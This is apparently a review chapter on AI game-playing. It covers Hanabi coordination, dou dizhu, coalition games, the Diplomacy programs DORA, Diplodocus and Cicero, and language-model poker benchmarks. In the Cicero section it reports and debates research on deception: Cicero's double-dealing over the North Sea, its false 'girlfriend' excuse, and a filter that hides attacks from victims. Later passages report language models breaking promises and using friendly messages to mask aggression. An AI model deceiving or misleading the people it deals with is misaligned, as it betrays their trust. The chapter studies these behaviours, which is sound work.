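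Forkel and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary self-play can do better still with a larger bonus for keeping play random. Many learning programs, including the one for Generals.io, earn such a bonus. Forkel and colleagues made it about five times larger than usual and, after training, had the program always take its most probable action. A small game shows why this might work. Two players choose A, B or C at once. They earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and earn 1 if anyone chooses C. Ordinary training ends at A in some runs and at B in others, so players trained separately average 0 together. But against a partner who is still choosing almost at random, A and B each earn about 1/3 on average, while C earns 1. If the bonus keeps both players random for long enough, they learn to choose C, which earns 1 with any partner.

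In any cooperative game, a large enough bonus for randomness provably leads training to the same strategy from any starting point, and that strategy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers idealised training on a table of probabilities, not a neural network.

The table gives average two-player scores out of 25. The last column gives each program's score when paired with a bot that Hu and colleagues trained to copy people's moves from an online game site.

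| Method | With itself | With separately trained copies | With the bot that copies people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play (retrained in 2021) | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| Self-play with a large randomness bonus | 24.49 | 24.46 | – |

With five players, the large bonus raised cross-play from 0.32 to 23.59. It does harm in games where cooperation depends on a partner acting reliably. If showing Bob the pet reduces the payoff by 8, it is still the best plan, worth 2. But the bonus keeps Bob's play partly random, so he will often guess wrong even after seeing the pet, and Alice learns to end the game for 1 instead. In Yokai, another cooperative game used in these tests, separate runs agreed only when the bonus was so large that the program hardly learned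 to play.

Cross-play usually pairs runs of the same code that used different random numbers, which might make strangers look more compatible than they are. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this for other-play by training 22 variants with different network designs and settings and keeping the 11 that played competently. In Yokai, partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 and partners from different variants 4.85, so pairing runs of the same code looks reasonable. However, one team wrote all the variants, and another laboratory working only from the published description might write a program that differs in ways the team did not think of.

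### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the other-play program and one with a self-play program, and both programs faced the same decks. Teams averaged 15.75 points with other-play and 9.15 with self-play, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games, respectively. Other-play did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The comparison is convincing despite the small sample, but the scores are higher than they would be under the official rules, because teams that lost all their lives kept their points.

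People also find it hard to play with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which people played two-player Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, who were either programs or experts with more than 500 hours of experience. Random usernames hid who was who, and the programs paused before difficult moves. Two programs that had learned from human games scored higher as partners than the experts did. The programs tended to do best with less experienced players, while experts were clearly better partners for other experts. The groups were small, however, and two-player Hanabi is not popular among advanced players, who mostly play with people they know.

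Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built bots to stand in for human players. They started from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live, whose players follow a shared set of conventions. A network trained only to copy these games lost every life in 11% to 18% of its two-player games and about 70% of its three-player games, because a single unusual position could make it play badly. The team then trained it further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the human style. The resulting two-player bots lost all their lives in at most 0.1% of games and still predicted 63% of people's moves.

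Researchers can enter a program in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, where it plays 1,000 games with these bots. The bots stay on the organisers' server, and entrants get only 3,079 human games to learn from. When the challenge opened in June 2025, the two-player results were:

| Program | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 |
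| Trained to partner a copy of human play | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Trained against a pool of self-play programs | none | 14.01 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Copy of human play | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Trained to partner a copy of human play, for comparison | all 101,096 | 22.59 |

The best entry was trained without any human games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot make good use of a small amount of human data. With enough human data, the same method comes close to the 22.76 that the human-like bots score among themselves, as the last row shows. In three-player games, where they had no off-belief program to test, no entry averaged above 15.

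These bots are a better test than cross-play, in which other-play scored almost as high as off-belief learning. But they all come from one community with its own conventions, and someone who learned Hanabi at home would play differently. Forkel and colleagues paired their programs only with other programs, so it is unknown whether the programs' higher cross-play scores would carry over to games with people.

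### Teams that face an opponent

Partners who face an opponent need to understand each other and also be unpredictable to the opponent. Suppose two teammates and an opponent simultaneously choose left or right. The team earns 1 if the teammates match and the opponent chooses the other side, and 0 otherwise. If each teammate tosses a coin, there is a 1/4 chance that both choose left and a 1/4 chance that both choose right. Whichever side the opponent chooses, the team wins in only one of these cases, so it averages 1/4. No other pair of separate strategies guarantees more.

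The teammates can double this without communicating during the game if they toss a coin many times beforehand and both memorise the results. By following this shared list, they always match, the opponent can only guess, and the team earns 1/2. The opponent can hold the team to 1/2 by tossing a coin, but no lower. Without the list, the team can guarantee only 1/4, but the opponent cannot be sure of holding it below 1/2. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap between two players, and a plan agreed in advance closes it here by making the team act as a single player.

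That single player, however, forgets what it has seen. In dou dizhu, one player (the landlord) competes against two cooperating peasants. The team knows the first peasant's cards when that peasant moves, but only the second peasant's cards when the second moves. CFR's guarantee and the sequence form both fail here because they require players who never forget. The payoff contains a product of the two peasants' choices, and the sequence form cannot replace it with a single variable because each peasant chooses without knowing the other's cards.

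A program could instead use a separate variable for every combination of the peasants' complete plans, but even if each peasant had only 64 plans, as many as the second player has in Kuhn poker, the program would need 4,096 variables. Finding a team's best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all such games.

Dou dizhu is far too complex to calculate exactly. The landlord starts with 20 cards, three of which everyone has seen, and each peasant starts with 17. The first player to empty their hand wins, and if that player is a peasant, both peasants win. For each peasant, the 34 cards they haven't seen could be divided between the other two players in about 2.3 billion ways, though many are equivalent because suits don't matter.

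The leading programs train both peasants together and rely on self-play to teach them to cooperate, rather than computing a joint plan. DouZero (2021) learned this way to estimate the value of each legal play from the cards its player could see. During training, PerfectDou (2022) gave the part of its network that judges positions access to every hand, while the part that chooses plays had access only to its own player's hand. Ataraxos added its belief network and search, and trained its policy for two days on four graphics processors.

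Each pair of programs played the same deals twice, swapping roles. The table shows average points per game, with standard errors.

| | Against PerfectDou | Against DouZero |
|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | 0.199 ± 0.015 | 0.350 ± 0.016 |
| Ataraxos without search | 0.152 ± 0.004 | 0.286 ± 0.004 |
| PerfectDou | – | 0.142 ± 0.004 |

Ataraxos won 0.855 points per game against PerfectDou when playing as the peasants and lost 0.456 when playing as the landlord. The figure in the table is half the difference.

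Sokota's team suggests that search is especially useful for coordinating the two peasants, but their results support this only weakly. Adding search improved results against the network without search by 0.120 points for the peasants and 0.095 for the landlord, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure (about 0.037). The two peasants were also always copies of the same program. Nobody has reported how well Ataraxos plays dou dizhu with an unfamiliar partner, the situation in which self-play programs failed at Hanabi.

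## What happens when players can make agreements and break them?

The two peasants in dou dizhu can trust each other to follow an agreed plan, because they win or lose together. Players who each want the largest share may gain by breaking an agreement once they no longer need it. Game theorists first studied the simpler case in which something outside the game, such as a court, enforces agreements.

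### When agreements bind

In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern described games in which players can make agreements by listing what each group of players, or coalition, can secure whatever the others do. Suppose any two of Alice, Bob and Carol can outvote the third, take a prize of 1 and divide it as they like. Each player alone can secure 0, while any pair, or all three together, can secure 1.

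Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have 1 to divide, and any two of them can agree to take it all. If Alice and Bob agree on half each, Carol can offer Bob 0.6 and keep 0.4. Alice can then offer Carol half, and Bob, who is now left out, can make a better offer to one of them. The bidding can go on forever. The core, which Donald Gillies introduced in the 1950s, is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least as much as it could secure by itself. Here any pair can secure 1, so each pair's shares would have to total at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. The core is therefore empty, and whichever pair forms an alliance, another pair can do better.

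The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, the same year as his stochastic games, measures how much each player contributes. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, a player's Shapley value is the average amount their arrival adds to what the group can secure. The table shows who completes a winning group in each order, first in the majority game and then in a version where no group can win without Alice.

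| Order of arrival | Majority game | Alice has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | Bob | Bob |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | Carol | Carol |
| Bob, Alice, Carol | Alice | Alice |
| Bob, Carol, Alice | Carol | Alice |
| Carol, Alice, Bob | Alice | Alice |
| Carol, Bob, Alice | Bob | Alice |

In the majority game each player completes the group in two of the six orders, so the Shapley value is 1/3 each. With the veto, Alice gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. The only division in the core then gives Alice everything, because Bob and Carol can always undercut each other to become her partner. The Shapley value measures contribution and does not predict what players will settle on. In the veto game, for example, it gives Alice and Bob 5/6 together, but they could take the whole prize by leaving Carol out.

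### Diplomacy without negotiation

Players in Diplomacy can make agreements, but nothing enforces them. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, a player can order a unit to hold, move, or support a neighbouring unit, including another player's. Forces of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs support, and the easiest way to get more support is to make an ally.

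Many games end in a draw, often because the other players combine to stop whoever is close to 18 centres. One common scoring system then gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equal players would each score 14.3%. If three players survive with 14, 12 and 8 centres, they score 48.5%, 35.6% and 15.8%. If the leader breaks an alliance with the second player and takes two of their centres, the leader's score rises to 61% and the second player's falls to 24%.

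Researchers first worked on "no-press" Diplomacy, a version without messages, in which players can signal only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so DORA's network proposes a few, and the program looks for better ones by making small changes to them. It then uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among these combinations, and the network learns from the result.

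In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where an equal share is about 14%, one DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games. One SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did poorly against each other. A single copy of one scored 3% against six copies of the other, and 7.5% with the roles reversed.

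These results resemble those from cross-play in Hanabi, but here the conventions concern moves instead of hints. For example, two allies may need one attacker and one supporter to take a province, and the plan fails if both attack or both support. DORA learned how to divide these roles without regard to what people usually do, so its units do not coordinate well with other players' units, and it gets little help.

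### Anchoring the search to human play

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which starts from a network trained to imitate people in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot takes the orders that this network considers most likely for every player, about five for each unit the player has, so it searches only moves that people might make. It then uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among these orders, assuming that everyone will play like the network afterwards.

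It can still drift away from human habits when it chooses among those moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a penalty for this, in a method called piKL. Each player's predicted strategy becomes

probability ∝ human probability × e^(value/λ),

where the human probability comes from the imitation network and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the magnet that Stratego programs use, with human play in place of random play.

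Suppose people in some position support their ally 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and attacking would raise the player's expected score by 0.05. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicts an attack 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it predicts one 94% of the time. In experiments by Jacob and colleagues, λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. A weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, produced a program that was slightly stronger than search without a penalty and also predicted people better.

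Diplodocus uses this method in self-play and during games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) had it assume that the other players are a mixture of types, some close to the imitation network and some more calculating. It therefore expects roughly human behaviour from others, but it plays with a very small λ itself, which leaves it free to choose the best response it can find.

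They tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid the people by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion. They also ended each game at a random time, so nobody knew which turn would be the last safe one for a betrayal. The table also includes SearchBot's earlier games on a public website and BRBot, which learned the best response to the imitation network. The margins are one standard error.

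| Program | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 116 | 26.6% ± 3.2% | 17th of 901 on the website |
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1st of 43 in the tournament |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3rd of 43 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6th of 43 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32nd of 43 |

DORA, which had beaten top players one against one, was only about average here. It trailed the better version of Diplodocus by nearly three standard errors, so that gap is unlikely to be luck. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could easily be luck, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not prove Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three experts judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. All three also picked a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like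 as an ally.

Diplodocus still played unconventionally despite anchoring. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra, who later worked on Cicero, recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved early into one of his home centres. When players cannot talk, they often treat this as an act of war. Diplodocus finished that game in a very strong position.

### Cicero

Cicero, a program from Meta, was the first to reach human level in full Diplomacy, where players negotiate in ordinary language. It combines the planning methods above with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

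1. Predict every other player's orders. An imitation network estimates what a person would do given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero, and piKL adjusts the estimate towards what would benefit the player.
2. Choose orders that do best against these predictions, with a small penalty for orders that do not fit what Cicero has said.
3. Before writing to a player, choose an "intent". This consists of Cicero's own planned orders and the orders it would most like the other player to give, chosen from those the player might plausibly accept.
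4. Have the language model write possible messages that fit the intent.
5. Filter out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position, and send one that passes.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan when time runs out.

To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers needed to know what human players had intended when they wrote their messages. The orders that players eventually gave are a poor guide, since a player may have lied or changed plans. The researchers therefore trained another model to infer orders from conversations, using only cases where the players seemed to have told the truth. Experts judged that 93% of the messages from Cicero's language model fitted the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that could see neither the board nor an intent.

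Cicero predicts what other players will do after they reply to its messages, and does not try to detect lies directly. In one example it plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, the program puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and keeps its armies in place. If England agrees on condition that Cicero abandons two provinces, Cicero refuses because it calculates that this would leave it too exposed.

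Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It sent 5,277 messages to 82 different opponents. Its average score was 25.8%, which left an average of 12.4% for each of its six opponents in a game. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The players did not know they were facing a program, and only one mentioned a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

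### Did Cicero keep its word?

Bakhtin and colleagues conditioned Cicero's messages on the orders it actually planned for the current turn, partly to make it honest. They described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote that it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another example, it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. When a server failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it replied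 that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design explains some of this behavior, even if it had no plan to deceive. Cicero replans after every message, so it can make a promise that matches its plan and then drop the plan, and nothing in the program makes it warn the ally. Its intents for later turns came from a network that imitates people, so its promises about next year were not based on its own planning. The reply about the girlfriend did not concern orders, so there was no plan for it to match.

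Park and colleagues answer that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, since Cicero reassured England only after agreeing on the attack with Germany. This is their strongest example, though the message transcripts alone do not show which orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Cicero's message filters also leave room for deception. One removes messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, including those that reveal an attack to its victim. Another is meant to remove messages that contradict the intent, but it caught only 65% of them in a test, and Bakhtin and colleagues admit that some such messages got through.

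Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as deception. Cicero's designers compared each message with what the program planned to do at the time. Park and colleagues call a program deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others while pursuing something other than the truth, whatever its designers wanted. By that definition, Pluribus's bluffs are deceptive too. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero by its effect on other players, while accepting that its designers aimed for honesty. Diplomacy's rules allow lying, so the argument is more about how the designers described Cicero than about how it played. The transcripts show that allies could not rely on its word, but a handful of examples cannot show how often it broke promises, and so whether it was "largely" honest.

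### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured broken promises and persuasion in 24 new games of Diplomacy. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other places. The people knew they were playing against a program. They entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could tell when a conversation had changed a plan. Another program translated messages into orders. It counted a broken commitment when a player did not give an order they had promised, and a successful persuasion when a player gave an order that was not in their original plan but that someone had suggested.

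| Sender and receiver | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this count Cicero broke its word less often than people did, which supports its designers. But only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. It also looked only for specific orders and only as far back as the previous message, so it could not catch a false promise of alliance, as in several of Park and colleagues' examples. The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their impressions are weak evidence, since they correctly identified only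 five of the lies that people told one another.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it also held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if it had played only as well as the human players. A program as strong as the human players would win 20 or more in about one of every hundred such experiments. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins by tactics. In another 180 games between copies of Cicero, three players could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

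The 180 games are a poor test of how much talking helps against people, because copies of Cicero are the hardest players in the table to persuade. Distrust may also partly explain the low persuasion rate with people. By the end of a game, people could usually tell which players were Cicero, and they lied in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Negotiation can also help a player who never changes anyone's mind, because messages contain clues to what others will do, which Cicero uses in its predictions.

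Several results still support the tactical explanation. Cicero scored about as well against people as SearchBot and Diplodocus, which could not talk, although the bots faced different opponents under different rules. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Neither study had people play against a silent Cicero, which would be the most direct test.

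### Language models at Diplomacy since Cicero

Cicero needed a large archive of human games and a separate planning system. Researchers have since asked how well general language models play Diplomacy without either. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and o1 control of countries in games with two to five players, and ran each line-up with and without negotiation. *DipLLM* (2025) instead fine-tuned a language model to make strategic decisions in the game.

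*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents a test system that lets any language model play the full game, and applies it to 16 models. Selected models each played 20 games as France against the same set of opponents. Wongkamjan and colleagues cite earlier findings that France is the easiest country to play. A model with 24 billion parameters could finish a full game for about $1. A model's score is the sum of the year it survives to, its number of supply centres, and a bonus for each year by which it wins early. An extra year of survival counts as much as an extra centre, so a model that defends a small country to the end can outscore one that expands quickly and then collapses. The scores compare models under equal conditions, but they do not measure how a model would do against people or against Cicero.

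*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in each message, such as reassuring another player about their position, and relates them to success in the game for both people and language models. Such a link does not show that a tactic works, because players who are already winning may write differently from those who are losing.

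Training can also change how a model negotiates. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searched for traits that became more or less common as language models learned Diplomacy by trial and error. The models seemed to become less likely to collapse in the first few game years and to have less trouble submitting valid orders. Other candidate traits include building alliances around a shared enemy and using friendly messages to hide aggressive plans. A language model suggested these descriptions, so they are hypotheses about the models' behaviour and don't measure how often the models lied.

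Language models can also break promises without any training in Diplomacy. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading models in six simple games, in which they made public promises and then chose their actions. They broke their promises in about 57% of scenarios. This rate is not comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all its messages, including the many that contained no promise.

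## How well do general-purpose language models play these games?

Unlike Cicero, general-purpose language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini usually have no separate planner, but their training data includes strategy books, forum discussions and the output of equilibrium solvers. Poker gives the most precise measure of how well they use this knowledge, because researchers can test them against a program that plays close to equilibrium.

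### Poker against a near-equilibrium program

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues had 13 models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI. At every turn, the model read a text description of the hand and replied with an action and its reasons, without a calculator or other tools. AIVAT removed most of the luck from the scores. In May, Li and colleagues, the developers of PokerSkill, ran the same test on two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The error margins are one standard error.

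| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Slumbot (2018 computer champion) | 19.4 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Folding every hand | 64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Choosing legal actions at random | 284.9 ± 30.0 |

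At poker, GPT-4, from 2023, lost twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. Three years later, GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth as much. The top few models are too close together to rank, and their losses are similar to those of Slumbot, a specialized poker program. They are still far from the level of GTO Wizard AI, given that a strong professional expects to win only about 5 big blinds per 100 hands from weaker players.

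### Misread cards and predictable play

Some losses come from models misreading their cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about its own cards in around 2% of hands, usually about whether its two cards were of the same suit. It tended to make this mistake at the start of a hand and carry it through to the end. In one example quoted by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table, but reasoned that it had a worthless king and queen.

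A deeper fault is that the models base each decision on the hand they hold instead of all the hands they could hold. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards were dealt only with its best hands, and called with nearly everything else. Each decision may look sensible alone, but an opponent who notices the pattern can fold to almost every re-raise. The models also randomised much less than GTO Wizard AI.

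Because GTO Wizard AI never adapts to its opponent, it gains from actions that are wrong for the hand, but not from acceptable actions that a model chooses too often or too rarely. For example, suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker always bets the king and never bluffs with the jack. An equilibrium player 2, who calls with the queen a third of the time, wins 1/18 of a unit per hand, the same as against a perfect player. A player 2 who exploits this by always folding the queen to a bet wins 1/9.

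The losses in the table are therefore lower bounds on exploitability, which could be much higher. Measuring it would be expensive. Even local best response needs the model's probability of each action with every set of cards it might hold, and GPT-5.4 cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time to play 5,000 hands.

### Saying one thing and doing another

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' explanations with their play in Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em. The models ranged from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to OpenAI's o4-mini. All eight lost to CFR+ in Leduc hold'em, although some beat learning programs that do not aim for equilibrium.

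In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that a ten and a three were weak and that it should fold, and then it raised. GPT-4o wrongly called a king and a ten weak, although they win about 60% of the time. Dai and colleagues had another language model score 20 explanations from each of five of the eight models on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.53 for acting as it had reasoned but only 0.18 for getting the facts right, while o4-mini scored 1.85 and 1.56 respectively. By this measure, factual errors were a larger problem than acting against their own reasoning, especially for small models. The samples were small, and all eight models are older than those at the top of the table above.

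### Rules, solvers and training

PokerSkill tries to correct these faults without changing the model. At each decision it works as follows.

1. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting. It assigns the hand to one of 23 classes and the betting so far to one of about 60 patterns.
2. The code looks up advice that expert players wrote for this situation. It also works out which actions are still reasonable, using a budget for each class of hand. A pair with the highest shared card, for example, can usually bet in two rounds and call in three, and larger bets use up more of the budget.
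3. The model chooses among the remaining actions, and the code checks that the choice is legal.

| Player | Alone (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules with no model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The rules cut the models' losses by 49% to 61%. Without a model, the program always took the first action the rules allowed, and it lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 did alone. GPT-5.5 with the rules therefore did better than the rules alone, by more than twice the standard error. It is unclear whether the two Claude models also improved on the rules.

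Li and colleagues argue that the models already know good strategy and only fail to apply the right idea at the right moment. Their experiment does not establish this, because the rules also supply knowledge, including tables of how often to play each starting hand. Some of the gain may also come from the code reading the cards correctly. Giving the model the labels but no advice would help separate these explanations.

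Dai and colleagues first tried training a model. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 examples that each paired a CFR+ action with a professional-style explanation, then used reinforcement learning to reward actions with low regret. The explanations improved, but the play was still not competitive. They cite an earlier finding that a language model needs at least 400,000 examples to master Leduc hold'em. That is more than a thousand for each of the game's 288 information sets, which CFR handles with a small table.

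ToolPoker trains a model to call an outside solver. One call returns the equilibrium action, the chance of winning and the hands each player is likely to have. ToolPoker played much better and gave more accurate explanations. But the solver chooses the action, so the playing results mainly show that a model can learn to call the solver and follow its answer. They give little evidence of whether the model could find the action itself.

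### Models that write the player

A model can also write a program to play for it. The program does not misread its cards, can randomise with exact probabilities and uses almost no compute per hand. This tests whether the model knows good algorithms and can write working code, not how well it judges situations during a hand.

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had leading models write poker programs and improve them over five stages. The programs then played six-player matches, and Claude 4 Sonnet's came first. The best models tended to write balanced or aggressive players, while lower-ranked models wrote more defensive ones. Since the programs played only one another, the ranking does not show how close any of them came to equilibrium. The strongest result of this kind so far is probably VAD-CFR, the variant of CFR that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, although the model started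 from an algorithm that already worked.

### What a tournament can show

Most public rankings come from models playing each other. The largest is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the data-science site Kaggle. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a poker contest between ten models. Each pair played 20,000 hands, in matches of 100 hands. They played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so neither model benefited from better cards. Models saw both players' cards after every hand, so they had a chance to learn each other's habits.

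GPT-5.2 won the most of any model, 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini lost the most, 94.9. The two models raised about equally often when they acted first (92% of hands for GPT-5.2 and 98% for GPT-5 mini), so the difference in their results must come mostly from later decisions.

A language model's poker results against other models do not predict its results against a near-equilibrium program. In Game Arena, Grok 4 won 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.5 won 17.6, but against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 lost 60 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 22.3. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so much of its Game Arena winnings came from large wins over weak players. The two tests also used different stack sizes and prompts, which may explain part of the reversal.

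Smaller tournaments have the more basic problem of a large margin of error. If the result of a hand has a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, as in the AIVAT self-play experiment, the margin depends on the number of hands as follows.

| Contest | Hands per model | Margin of error (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Poker Arena | up to 1,000 | ± 81 |
| PokerBattle | about 3,800 | ± 41 |
| Game Arena | 180,000 | ± 6 |

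These figures are rough because the two smaller contests seated more than two players. The estimate for Game Arena is close to the published margin for GPT-5.2, which is about 7.

PokerBattle was a five-day contest between nine models in 2025. According to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, o3 came first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second. In Game Arena, o3 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 17 bb/100, a gap too small to detect reliably in PokerBattle's 3,800 hands. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 finished only marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Flash there, but outscored it by 41 bb/100 in Game Arena. *Poker Arena* (2026) rates seven models on nine measures, and four of them lead on at least one. It also reports that a memory of earlier hands helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude, but 1,000 hands are too few to settle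 whether memory helps.

A short tournament can expose a model that misunderstands the rules or plays an extreme style, but it cannot rank models of similar strength. Game Arena streamed a knockout contest between eight models in February 2026, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues based their analysis on the full set of matches.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the newest ratings, covering 28 models and nearly 30,000 poker matches up to October 8, 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads with 439 points, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412. The 27-point gap means GPT-6 Astra should win about 54% of its 100-hand matches against GPT-5.5. Luck decides so many matches of this length that winning 54% of them requires an edge of roughly 13 bb/100. The confidence intervals overlap, so the real edge could be close to zero or about twice as large. The ratings therefore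 do not show how much of GPT-5.5's deficit against GTO Wizard AI the newer model has made up.

Skill at one hidden-information game does not reliably carry over to another. Game Arena also includes Dark Hex, in which players try to connect two sides of a board and discover an opponent's stone only when they try to play on top of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash came last of 28 in poker but fifth of 39 in Dark Hex. GPT-6 Astra came only 18th in Dark Hex.

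### Games of talk and hidden roles

In Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion. Game Arena's version has eight players, two of them werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose someone to eliminate, a doctor may protect one player, and a seer learns one player's role. Each day the survivors debate and vote to remove someone. The villagers win if they remove both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

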